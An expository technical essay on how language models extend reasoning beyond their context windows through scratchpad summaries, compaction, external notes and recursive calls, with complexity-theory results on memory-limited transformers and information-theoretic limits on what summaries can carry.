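# Reasoning Beyond the Context Window: Summaries, Compaction, External Notes and Recursive Restarts

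## Context windows and the ways to keep reasoning past them

A large language model reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token can be a single character, a whole word, or a fragment of a longer word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. The model adds each new token to the text, then predicts the next one from the whole text.

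The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can attend to at once. According to Anthropic's developer page *Context windows*, it holds, besides the user's question, the standing instructions, tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and the reply the model is still writing. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its recent Claude models and 200,000 for the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight long novels.

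Reasoning also takes up space in the context window, because current models usually write out a chain of thought, token by token, before they answer or act. Most of these models are transformers, which perform a fixed amount of computation per token, so they have to write down intermediate results in a calculation with many dependent steps. Reasoning is serial when every step needs the result of the one before, and extra workers cannot speed it up. For example, if each term of a sequence is made by scrambling the previous term, a thousand workers cannot reach the thousandth term any sooner than one can.

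OpenAI tells developers that its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. The user never sees these tokens, but they take up space in the context window, so a response can run out of room before any visible answer appears. Hard problems take more. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite 81,000 tokens for Qwen3.5 and 96,000 for Kimi-K2.5, two openly available models, on a single competition mathematics question. For agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor, they cite an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns per programming problem. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total probably counts text again each time the model rereads it.

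### Why a larger window does not settle the matter

Context windows and output limits have grown quickly. Kumari's *From coding to cyber defence* (2026) reports that Google raised the amount its Gemini 4 Argon can write in one run from 64,000 tokens to a million, which lets the model split long work into fewer sessions. A million tokens is ample for a competition problem that takes 96,000, but longer reasoning becomes expensive and less accurate well before it reaches the nominal limit.

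Long contexts require more computation because of attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each new token to the earlier ones. The model stores the internal states of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, but it still has to read them for every token it writes. Writing *n* tokens therefore takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number. *InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this quadratic growth by periodically replacing the context with a short summary and letting it grow again, so that its length over time follows a sawtooth pattern. If *N* tokens of reasoning run through windows of *L* tokens each, the comparisons fall from about *N*²/2 to about *NL*/2. For 10 million tokens in windows of 200,000, that is a fiftyfold reduction. Some newer architectures compare each token with only part of the past, which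 reduces computation but also gives the model less access to earlier tokens.

Researchers call the decline in a model's performance as its context fills "context rot". *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents, at context lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate at 128,000 tokens, with a median drop of 10.4 percentage points.

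Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied something closer to sustained reasoning. They gave four large open models, with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, research questions that require many successive web searches. As the record of a search grew, accuracy dropped sharply, and the models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they marked as doubtful, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the model GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs in one of those two ways. Hard questions also produce long searches, so the decline alone doesn't show that length is the cause, but Xia and colleagues also tested interventions. Telling the model to keep searching lowered the rate only to 57.8%. Replacing the context with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens, about a sixth of the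 window, lowered the rate to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. Summarizing also led the model to make more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain comes from extra searching.

Length alone may do little harm to the strongest models. In one test, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of abstract puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to about 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, which is within the noise. The test cannot reveal any loss below 99,000 tokens because the shorter version was already about that long. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over 256,000 to a million tokens.

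*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It reports tests on five small models. Up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler barely reduced accuracy in four of them, while a few sentences that contradicted the relevant evidence eliminated most of it. The share of attention that the evidence kept explained 35 to 58% of the variation in accuracy loss, and the logarithm of length explained only 2 to 8%. Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters provide weak evidence about frontier models, but the explanation fits the search experiments. It also implies a particular problem for long reasoning, because a chain of thought fills its own window with competing material, such as abandoned approaches, superseded values and conclusions that later turned out to be wrong.

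### The loop

Techniques for reasoning past the context window all split the reasoning into segments, each within a single context window. The context empties at the boundary between segments, and the carried state is whatever passes from the old context into the new one.

1. Reason for one segment, starting from the question and the carried state, if there is one.
2. Produce a new carried state from what the context now holds.
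3. Empty the context.
4. Restart from the question and the new carried state, and repeat until an answer appears.

Let *q* be the question, *r*ₖ the *k*-th segment and *s*ₖ the state carried out of it. The model writes *r*ₖ from (*q*, *s*ₖ₋₁), and a procedure *C* then computes *s*ₖ = *C*(*q*, *s*ₖ₋₁, *r*ₖ). After that, *r*ₖ leaves the context. If the model has no other store to consult, *s*ₖ must contain everything it will later use from the first *k* segments. The techniques differ in what they put into the segment, how they compute *C*, and whether they keep anything outside the context.

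**Scratchpad summaries** apply the loop only to the chain of thought. InftyThink is the simplest example. The model reads the question and its last summary, reasons briefly, and writes a new summary that replaces the old one. It stops when it writes a conclusion instead of a summary. Yan and colleagues trained models on segments of at most 4,000 tokens, far fewer than their context windows allow.

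**Compaction** applies summarization to a whole working context, which for an agent includes instructions, file contents, search results and error messages as well as reasoning. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the process for Pi, the company's programming agent. When the context nears the limit, the harness (the software that builds the model's context and runs its tools) makes a separate request for a structured summary of the older material, with sections for the goal, the progress and the key decisions. The new context consists of the standing instructions, the tool definitions, that summary and roughly the most recent 20,000 tokens, word for word.

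When a model compacts its context matters as well as what it keeps. Li and colleagues let the model decide when to compact, using a short list of conditions that favor compacting after it has settled a sub-problem and rule it out in the middle of a derivation. Many systems compact early to avoid context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, a small fraction of the window.

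**External notes** are text stored outside the context, in files or a database, that the model can read back later. The carried state can then shrink to a reminder of what the notes contain and where they are. The stored text stays intact, so a poor summary no longer destroys the original. The difficulty is then retrieval, because the model has to recognize that it needs information no longer in its context and find the right passage among similar ones. Chen and colleagues describe retrieval as brittle when the stored fragments are noisy or alike.

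**Recursive calls** give part of the problem to a new run of the model, which works in its own window and returns only its result. Xia and colleagues tested this design in FoldAgent, where the main run assigns a task to a sub-agent through a tool call and receives a summarized outcome. The sub-agent's context ends when it returns, and the calling run keeps its own context, which grows only by the length of the answer. If each answer takes 5,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window has room for at most 40 of them, but producing those answers could take 8 million tokens of work if each sub-agent fills a window of the same size. Calls can make further calls, so the total multiplies with each level. When one sub-task depends on another's result, the runs still have to happen in order, and the later run receives only what the earlier run included in its answer.

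These ideas predate current reasoning models. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues at Google introduced the scratchpad, training models to write out the intermediate steps of long additions and program runs before giving a result, all within one window. The same year, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize passages of a book and then summarize the summaries, until one summary covered a novel far too long for the model to read at once. In *MemGPT* (2023), Packer and colleagues added external storage. They treated the window as a computer's main memory and the external storage as its disk, and gave the model functions to move text between the two.

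### Ten million tokens in 52 windows

Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens and carries 5,000 across each boundary. Leave aside the space that the question and instructions take. The first window holds 200,000 tokens of reasoning, and each later one adds 195,000, because the carried state occupies the rest. After 51 windows the model has written 9,950,000 tokens, so a chain of 10 million needs a 52nd window and crosses 51 boundaries. (If the model writes each summary inside the window that it summarizes, the count rises to 53 windows and 52 boundaries.)

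At the first boundary, a 5,000-token summary replaces 200,000 tokens, or 40 tokens for each one kept. By the last, a summary of the same size represents everything before it, or nearly 2,000 tokens for each one kept. A million-token window would cut the number of boundaries from 51 to 10, but the final summary would still represent almost 10 million tokens in 5,000. Compacting earlier increases the number of boundaries. A harness that compacts at 20,000 tokens and also carries 5,000 tokens forward would have 666 boundaries in the same chain.

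Compaction also takes time. In the agents that Chen and colleagues measured, it accounted for 26 to 44% of total running time, because the agent waits while the model writes the summary.

### The claim at issue

Yan and colleagues say that their method "enables unbounded reasoning depth" at a bounded computational cost. This is a fair description of the loop, since nothing in the procedure forces it to stop. But their experiments cap it at ten rounds of 4,000-token segments, or about 40,000 tokens in total, which is well inside the context window of any current model.

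Some argue, more ambitiously, that digital minds in general could sustain a chain of serial reasoning longer than any person or organization can. People tire, forget and die. Organizations outlast them, but only by passing work between people through documents and conversation, which lose much of what each person understood. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a digital mind would take about 28 hours to produce the chain of 10 million tokens, and a year of uninterrupted reasoning would produce about 3.2 billion.

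With the window and summary sizes from the example, that year contains about 16,000 boundaries. At each one, a new reader takes over with the question and a handover note, much as in the organization. Earendil likens a good compaction to the briefing that one shift gives the next. The model's advantage over an organization then depends on how good the notes are and whether the reader can go back to the originals.

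A short note is enough for some problems, such as a search that checks whole numbers one by one for a counterexample, which needs to carry forward only the number it has reached. Open-ended research is harder to summarize because later steps may depend on a detail that looked incidental when the summary was written, and Chen and colleagues argue that no summarizer can identify that detail in advance. The question to test is therefore how much of the supposed advantage in serial reasoning remains, and for which kinds of problem, when every step past the first window depends on a short carried state.

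## What a reasoner with limited memory can compute in principle

Computer scientists measure a computation by the steps it takes and the memory it uses. They usually define both for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells that hold one symbol each, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed set of internal states. At each step, it uses its current state and the symbol under the head to look up in a fixed table what to write, which state to enter and whether to move the head left or right. With enough steps and tape, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can.

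Time is the number of steps before the machine halts, and space is the number of different cells its head visits. The head reaches at most one new cell per step, so a computation that uses a lot of space also takes a lot of time. But a computation can take a lot of time while using little space. For example, a machine can count in binary through all of the roughly 10¹⁵ values that fit in 50 cells, storing only the current one.

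Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how the steps and memory needed to solve them grow with the length *n* of the input. The class P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however many steps that takes. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger, though nobody has proved it. A standard hard problem in PSPACE is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, for example whether some value of *x* makes a logical formula true for every value of *y*. Trying the combinations one by one can take about 2ᵏ steps for *k* variables, but the search has to store little beyond the current combination.

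A model that must empty its context can carry out a very long chain of reasoning in a small window if the problem needs little memory and the context has to grow only with that memory (space). If the context must instead grow with the number of steps (time), the window limits the length of every chain.

### Keeping every token in view

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied the ordinary case, in which the model can attend to everything it has written. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers immediately can't decide in general whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. A chain of thought proportional in length to the input lets it simulate any finite-state machine. With a chain of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial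 time.

The proof shows how a transformer can carry out one Turing machine step per token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey, outlines the method. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it uses this record to find the symbol under the head. It adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol written then. For example, if the head started at cell 0 and has since moved right, right and left, it is at cell 1, so the transformer looks for the most recent token that wrote to cell 1.

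This method needs the whole history, so the window has to hold the input and one token for every step. The result is limited to P because a polynomial number of tokens, each taking a polynomial amount of computation, adds up to a polynomial amount in total. Evaluating a quantified formula with 50 variables could require on the order of 10¹⁵ tokens, all in the window at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealized form of attention and let the model's numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. This requires only modest precision, since the base-2 logarithm of 10 million is about 23. The construction is impractical for long chains because of the window size it requires.

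### Erasing finished thoughts

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, let the model delete reasoning that it has finished with. They add three special tokens to its vocabulary. The first opens a piece of thinking, the second separates the thinking from its result, and the third closes it. With {, / and } standing for these markers, the reduction rule is

*C* { *T* / *A* } ⇒ *C A*

Here *C* is everything before the opening marker, *T* is the thinking and *A* is the answer. When the model writes a closing marker, the surrounding software deletes *T* and the three markers, leaving *C* followed by *A*. The model then continues from this shorter text. The rule matches the latest closing marker with the nearest separator before it, and that separator with the nearest opening marker before it, so inner thinking closes before outer thinking. During inner thinking, the model can still attend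 to all of *C*, whereas a fresh run started by a recursive call receives only what the caller passes to it.

As a small example, let *Q* be the question of whether some value of *x* makes "(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*)" true for both values of *y*. The model tries *x* = false first. An opening marker without a matching closing marker marks thinking that is still in progress.

| Reduction | Context when the model closes a piece of thinking | Context after the reduction |
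|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Q* {Try *x* false. {Set *y* true. Second part fails. / Fails for *y* true.} | *Q* {Try *x* false. Fails for *y* true. |
| 2 | *Q* {Try *x* false. Fails for *y* true. / *x* false fails.} | *Q* *x* false fails. |
| 3 | *Q* *x* false fails. {Try *x* true. {Set *y* true. Both parts hold. / Holds for *y* true.} | *Q* *x* false fails. {Try *x* true. Holds for *y* true. |
| 4 | *Q* *x* false fails. {Try *x* true. Holds for *y* true. {Set *y* false. Both parts hold. / Holds for *y* false.} | *Q* *x* false fails. {Try *x* true. Holds for *y* true. Holds for *y* false. |
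| 5 | *Q* *x* false fails. {Try *x* true. Holds for *y* true. Holds for *y* false. / *x* true works.} | *Q* *x* false fails. *x* true works. |

The model can now answer yes. The context never contained the details of more than one branch of the search. With *n* variables there can be 2ⁿ branches, but at most *n* pieces of thinking are open at once, so the context grows with *n* while the total number of tokens grows exponentially.

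The rule also covers summaries. If the answer begins with an opening marker, the reduction replaces the old thinking with a shorter text and leaves that text open for further work. InftyThink's scratchpad summaries work the same way.

Yang and colleagues proved that for any Turing machine there is a transformer of fixed size with which PENCIL produces the same output. If the machine takes *T* steps and uses *S* tape cells, PENCIL writes at most a constant multiple of *T* tokens, and its context never exceeds a constant multiple of *S*. With a context of polynomial length, PENCIL can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, while ordinary chain of thought with the same context can solve only problems in P.

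The proof depends on what the summary contains. Yang and colleagues define a state function, which maps a text to a shorter one that leads to the same next token. If two texts have the same state, they must still have the same state after any identical text is added to both. A summary that meets this definition keeps everything needed to generate the later tokens. For a Turing machine, it is enough to record the tape's contents, the head's position and the current internal state.

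How often the model summarizes also affects how many tokens it writes. Summarizing after every step would add *S* tokens of summary per step. PENCIL summarizes only once its working text is more than twice as long as the state. If the state stays at length *S*, each round starts with *S* tokens, adds about *S* steps of work, and ends with a new summary of *S* tokens. Over *T* steps, the model writes about 2*T* tokens, and the context peaks at about 3*S*. For a million steps with a state of 1,000 tokens, that means 2 million tokens and a peak of 3,000. Summarizing after every step would take about a billion tokens.

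Yang and colleagues also tested the method on logic puzzles. They ran standard solving algorithms, recorded each run with the three markers in place, and trained small transformers from scratch to reproduce the records. The comparison models learned from the same records, including the markers, but never erased anything. Both sets of models had a window of 2,048 tokens.

The hardest task was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out the color, nationality, pet and other attributes of five houses. A model with 25 million parameters answered 97 of 100 new puzzles correctly with erasure and 25 without it. Guessing among five houses would give about 20. On puzzles with three houses and three attributes, the score was 99 with or without erasure. Erasure shortened the longest record from 151,192 tokens to 3,335, which was still too long for the context window, so Yang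 and colleagues cut off the longest contexts. Most puzzles presumably needed less space.

On quantified formulas with ten variables, the longest record fell from 151,661 tokens to 649, and the model with erasure got every test formula right. The paper gives two accuracy figures for the model without erasure, 61% in the text and 73% in a table.

On the large puzzles, most of each comparison model's record fell outside its context window, so the gap mainly reflects the effect of that overflow. Yang and colleagues removed the window limit in a separate test on formulas with three to six variables, and PENCIL still needed less computation to train. In both tests, the solving algorithm had already placed the markers in the training data, so the models did not have to work out for themselves what was safe to discard.

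### How much memory a window provides

A model can also continue without summaries by dropping the oldest token from its window whenever it writes a new one. Li and Wang (2025) showed in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that transformers working this way, with a fixed number of parameters, fixed precision and a window of O(*s*(*n*)) tokens, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with O(*s*(*n*)) cells. This class of problems is called SPACE[*s*(*n*)], and the result holds for any *s*(*n*) that is at least *n*.

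One half of the proof shows that a Turing machine with O(*s*(*n*)) tape cells can solve any problem the transformer can. The machine keeps the latest *s*(*n*) tokens on its tape, computes the next one, deletes the oldest, and repeats.

For the other half, Li and Wang use the window as a queue that contains the whole tape in circular order. The model computes each new token from the newest token in the window, which holds the machine's state, and the oldest, which holds the symbol about to leave. To keep a symbol, the model writes it again at the end of the queue before it drops out. A move to the left can require a full rotation of the queue, so one machine step can take *s*(*n*) tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this number by using many queues of different lengths. When a transformer with 6,000 attention heads in total simulates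 a two-tape machine, the slowdown is at most a factor of 2, apart from constant factors, for any memory of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells.

The memory a computation needs can grow much more slowly than its running time. Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Williams that any Turing machine computation of *t* steps can be redone in space proportional to √(*t* log *t*). For 10 million steps, that is about 15,000 cells, up to a constant factor. The theorem limits only the memory, and the version that saves space may take far more steps.

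A model can also keep some of its memory outside the visible text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) considers transformers that run the same layers *L* times before writing each token. In its construction, the window and the number of written tokens both shrink by a factor of *L*, but the total internal state in the KV cache remains proportional to *s*(*n*), and the number of serial operations remains proportional to what it was before. The visible text can therefore be short even when the computation is long and needs a lot of memory. The construction assumes that the cache already contains the input in a suitable form.

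*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves the theorem closest to compaction. It covers the simplest summarizing loop, in which each new segment starts from the summary alone, without the question. For any Turing machine and any upper limit on its space, some transformer gives the machine's output on every input for which the machine stays within the limit. If the machine uses *t* steps and *s* cells on an input of length *n*, each segment has O(*s*) tokens and all segments together have O(*t* + *n*).

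The transformer's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the space limit. Without summaries, the same kind of construction needs a transformer whose size grows with the logarithm of the time limit. For the 50-cell counter, those logarithms are about 6 and 50. Brösamle and Eckstein also use standard softmax attention and low-precision arithmetic, so their transformers are closer to real models than those in the earlier proofs. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough in their construction for contexts up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

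### One fixed model with one fixed window

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to how researchers often interpret such results. A deployed model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed window of *N* tokens, but it must handle inputs of any length. Cui and colleagues therefore analyze the model, a rule for choosing the next token, and a context manager that chooses the window's contents as a single system. They restrict the manager to simple operations such as moving and deleting tokens, because a manager that could run arbitrary programs could compute anything computable, regardless of the model.

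If the manager summarizes, the system has only constant space, because everything it retains from one window to the next must fit into *N* tokens, however long the input. It can therefore recognize only regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can check.

A system whose only memory is a fixed-size window can't, for example, check whether the second half of an arbitrarily long text repeats the first. Suppose the window can hold *M* different contents. Once there are more than *M* possible first halves, two of them must leave the same contents in the window. The system will treat them alike from that point on, so it can't give the right answer for both.

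The result changes if the manager stores text outside the window. In what Cui and colleagues call appending, the model reads the first *N* tokens of a stored sequence. The manager then adds the model's new token to the end of the sequence and deletes the first token, so the sequence stays as long as the input. This system has exactly the power of a Turing machine with space proportional to *n*, and a window of two tokens is enough. Schuurmans and colleagues had earlier shown that a system whose storage can grow, because it can append up to two tokens per step, can carry out any computation. A system that reads from and writes to an unlimited external memory can too.

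These findings are consistent with the earlier theorems because those theorems let something grow with the size of the problem. The table compares them for a computation of *t* steps in *s* cells on an input of length *n*.

| Result | What the context keeps | Window | Tokens written | What else grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Every token | *n* + *t* | O(*t*) | Precision |
| Yang and colleagues | Open thinking and returned answers | O(*s*) | O(*t*) | Precision |
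| Li and Wang, first paper | The latest tokens | O(*s*) | O(*t* × *s*) | Distances in the positional encoding |
| Li and Wang, second paper | The latest tokens | *s* + 1 | O(*t* × *s*ᶜ), for any chosen *c* above 0 | Distances in the positional encoding |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | A summary and the current segment | O(*s*) | O(*t* + *n*) | Depth, width and, very slowly, precision |
| Cui and colleagues, summarizing | A summary and the current segment | Fixed | No limit | Nothing |

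In every row where the window grows only with *s*, the window provides memory in proportion to its length. Cui and colleagues found that when the window's length is fixed, so is the memory. They compare models with growing windows to circuits in computer science, where each input length needs its own circuit.

By the same standard, a laptop without external storage is a constant-space machine, since its memory doesn't grow with its input. It is still useful because the constant is large. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of states available to a fixed system rises exponentially with its working space. Their result is most informative about the choice of context manager, because summarizing leaves a fixed model with a fixed amount of memory, while external notes can add more.

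### When a finite memory must repeat itself

A reasoner with finite memory that follows fixed rules and receives no outside input must eventually halt or repeat the same cycle forever. With three bits of memory, for example, it has eight possible states, from 000 to 111, and each state determines the next. If it takes eight steps without halting, it has been in nine states, counting the one it started in. Only eight different states exist, so by the pigeonhole principle at least one must have occurred twice. Whatever followed the first occurrence will also follow the second, so the reasoner will never leave the cycle.

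A deterministic process with *m* bits of memory can run for at most 2ᵐ steps before it repeats a state. The same argument applies to a model that repeatedly restarts from the question *q* and its latest summary *s*ₖ. If the model always picks its most likely token and the harness adds nothing new, the question and the latest summary determine the next segment, which determines the next summary. If a summary recurs word for word, the model will therefore repeat the same work indefinitely. Random sampling can get it out of the cycle but doesn't increase the number of possible states. Notes, tool results and even a clock in the prompt count as part of the state, so they can make it larger than the summary alone.

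This limit is too remote to matter for real models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 5,000-token summaries is a 1 followed by 25,000 zeros. Most are gibberish, but the year of reasoning in the earlier example crosses only about 16,000 boundaries. A model may still get stuck and repeat its earlier reasoning, but not because it has run out of possible summaries.

The practical question is whether the data that later steps need will fit in the carried state. A search for a counterexample carries only one number, but the textbook method for solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns works on a table of about a million numbers. Even at one token per number, the table is 200 times as large as a 5,000-token summary, so the method fails at the first boundary unless the model stores the table elsewhere. A reasoner can sometimes discard a result and derive it again later,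 but this takes extra steps.

A small summary can also waste much of the window. Under the schedule in PENCIL's proof, the context peaks at about three times the length of the state, so a window of 200,000 tokens has room for a state of roughly 66,000. A harness that always cuts the summary to 5,000 tokens provides less than a tenth of that memory. A larger window would not help with a problem whose working data exceed 5,000 tokens, because the summary would still be too small.

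### Whether training finds the right weights

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them by hand to imitate a given Turing machine. They don't show whether training would ever produce those weights, a limit Zhou and Lu state for their own construction. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train on some tasks they can perform in theory, including imitating simple finite-state machines. Cui and colleagues want theorists to specify what a model can learn and with what resources, as well as what it could compute.

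Brösamle and Eckstein tested their theory by training transformers to imitate a Sudoku search algorithm that fills in a cell, continues until it reaches a contradiction, and then backtracks. One group of models wrote the search as a single chain. The other wrote it in segments of 512 tokens, each followed by a summary of the solver's current state. Models with six layers learned the task well with summaries. Without summaries, models of the same size did poorly on long searches, even though their training included searches of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Both findings fit the theory, in which a longer context requires a larger model.

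A 12-layer model with summaries went much further. Its training puzzles took at most 4,096 tokens each, but it solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each. At 512 tokens per segment, that is about 2,000 to 17,600 segments in a row.

So training can produce a model that continues reliably from its own summaries, at least on a favorable task. Sudoku is favorable because harder puzzles take more steps but hardly more memory, and because a known format captures everything the solver needs for its next step. The training data therefore contained a correct summary at every boundary. Nobody has defined such a format for open-ended research, so there is no correct summary for a model to imitate.

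## How much information a summary can carry, and how losses add up

A choice among *V* equally likely options carries log₂ *V* bits of information, so a token from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷, carries at most 17 bits. A 5,000-token summary therefore carries at most 85,000 bits, or about 10.6 kilobytes.

A text carries the maximum number of bits per token only if every token is equally likely at every position, which would make it gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At about four characters per token, a 5,000-token summary in plain prose carries 12,000 to 26,000 bits. Terse notes of the same length carry more if they are full of names and numbers.

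A model's internal states take up far more space than its text. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token. That makes 65,536 numbers per token, or about a million bits at 16 bits each. For the model's full window of 131,072 tokens, these keys and values, called the KV cache, occupy about 17 gigabytes, 1.6 million times as much as the 10.6-kilobyte summary.

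The size of the cache is a poor guide to how much information it holds. The model computes every number in the cache from the text and its fixed weights, so the cache can't contain more information about the problem than the text does. For 131,072 tokens, that is at most 280 kilobytes. A token's embedding, the string of numbers a model converts it into before processing it (Quanta Magazine, 2025), also takes up more space than its information requires. In Llama 3.1 8B, an embedding has 4,096 numbers, but 17 bits are enough to identify it because each token in the vocabulary has one fixed embedding.

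If the harness deletes the cache but keeps the text, the model can rebuild the cache from the text and loses only time. Ordinary compaction removes both, so the model then builds a new cache from the summary and whatever else remains in the context.

### Text as a bottleneck

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of AI development, compares a token with the residual stream, the vectors that carry information between a transformer's layers. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, a token carries 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one 16-bit number, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which quotes this comparison, explains that the model loses information when it reduces the residual stream to a probability for each possible next token, and loses more when it picks one. In "neuralese", the proposed alternative, a model feeds its internal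 vectors back into its early layers instead of going through text.

Within a segment, the comparison overstates the limit because later tokens can also attend to earlier internal states in the KV cache. But attention in each layer uses only states from the same depth, so a result from the late layers can get back to the early ones only as a token. At a segment boundary the old cache is discarded, so everything carried forward has to be written as text.

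*The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* argues that small errors in continuous vectors would grow as a model fed them back repeatedly, whereas converting the vectors to tokens removes the noise. This matters more when there are many context boundaries to cross. With text summaries, a model can copy a number from summary to summary 51 times without changing a digit. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* suggests decoding each vector into several tokens or whole sentences, though a commenter doubts that people could still read the result. A vector of 4,096 numbers nominally holds as many bits as about 3,900 tokens, but the text can be shorter if most of those bits are redundant.

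### Why later summaries cannot restore a loss

Suppose the first segment establishes which component *X* of a machine's 1,024 components is faulty. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. If all components are equally likely to be faulty, a summary that identifies the faulty one carries 10 bits about *X*, while a summary that gives only the half of the machine it is in carries 1 bit.

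The data processing inequality states that if the second summary *s*₂ depends on *X* only through the first summary *s*₁, then

*I*(*X*; *s*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*; *s*₁)

The proof adds up what the two summaries jointly reveal about *X* in either order:

*I*(*X*; *s*₁) + *I*(*X*; *s*₂ | *s*₁) = *I*(*X*; *s*₂) + *I*(*X*; *s*₁ | *s*₂)

The second term on the left is zero, because *s*₂ adds nothing about *X* for a reader who already has *s*₁. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *s*₂) can't exceed *I*(*X*; *s*₁).

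The same argument applies at every later boundary. If the first summary records only which half of the machine the component is in, the hundredth can't carry more than that 1 bit. It may still name a component, because models sometimes fill gaps with plausible detail, but the name will be right only once in 512 cases.

Lost information can return only if the model has another route to it besides the carried state:

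- **Recomputation.** The model can derive a result again if the question and the carried state still determine it. A large number determines its prime factors, for example, so a note of the factors adds no information in Shannon's sense, even if finding them took a week. In such cases, the boundary destroys work, and the model pays for it again. A result that took 150,000 tokens to derive uses up most of another 200,000-token window.
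- **Rereading a source.** The model can open the file again, repeat the search or rerun the test. The source must still exist, and the model has to realize that it should look.
- **Knowledge in the weights.** The model can recall a standard theorem or the name of a common programming function from its training. Its weights don't contain the events of the current run, such as which approaches it has already tried.

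Failed approaches are especially easy to lose because, unlike a working program saved on disk, they often leave no trace outside the reasoning. A model that forgets a failed approach may use another segment trying it again.

### What makes a summary sufficient

A summary is sufficient if the full history adds no information about what the model should do next. Let *R* be the reasoning so far and *Y* the later steps the model would take with the full history. The summary *s* is sufficient for question *q* if *I*(*Y*; *R* | *s*, *q*) = 0. The state function of Yang and colleagues is an exact version of this idea. A complete copy of the reasoning is always sufficient, so the difficulty is finding a much shorter summary that is nearly sufficient.

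Yan and colleagues formalize this trade-off in an appendix to *InftyThink+* (2026), the successor to InftyThink. They use the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000, and define the best summary as the one that minimizes

*I*(*s*; *R* | *q*) − *β* *I*(*s*; *A* | *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term measures how much of the reasoning the summary retains, and the second measures how much the summary reveals about whether the answer will be correct. A larger *β* gives more weight to the second. Since *A* has only two values, the summary can reveal at most 1 bit about it, so a summary that retains 20,000 bits of the reasoning scores better than an empty one only if *β* is above 20,000.

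The formula illustrates the trade-off well but is a poor target to optimize literally, because predicting success differs from causing it. If every summary led to the right answer, *A* would always be 1. A summary could not reduce any uncertainty about *A*, so the second term would be zero and an empty summary would score best. The amount of information a summary carries about the later steps would be a better measure.

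Yan and colleagues use the framework to argue that a model can't learn the best summaries by imitation alone. Another model wrote their example summaries from the question and the reasoning, without regard to whether each summary would lead to a correct answer. Training on them therefore rewards resemblance to the examples, and the objective doesn't include *A*. The imitated summaries may still be good if the other model writes good ones.

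Yan and colleagues also argue that the best summary depends on the model that reads it. One model may need the summary to include an intermediate result that another could easily rederive. They therefore reward the model for reaching correct final answers after continuing from its own summaries.

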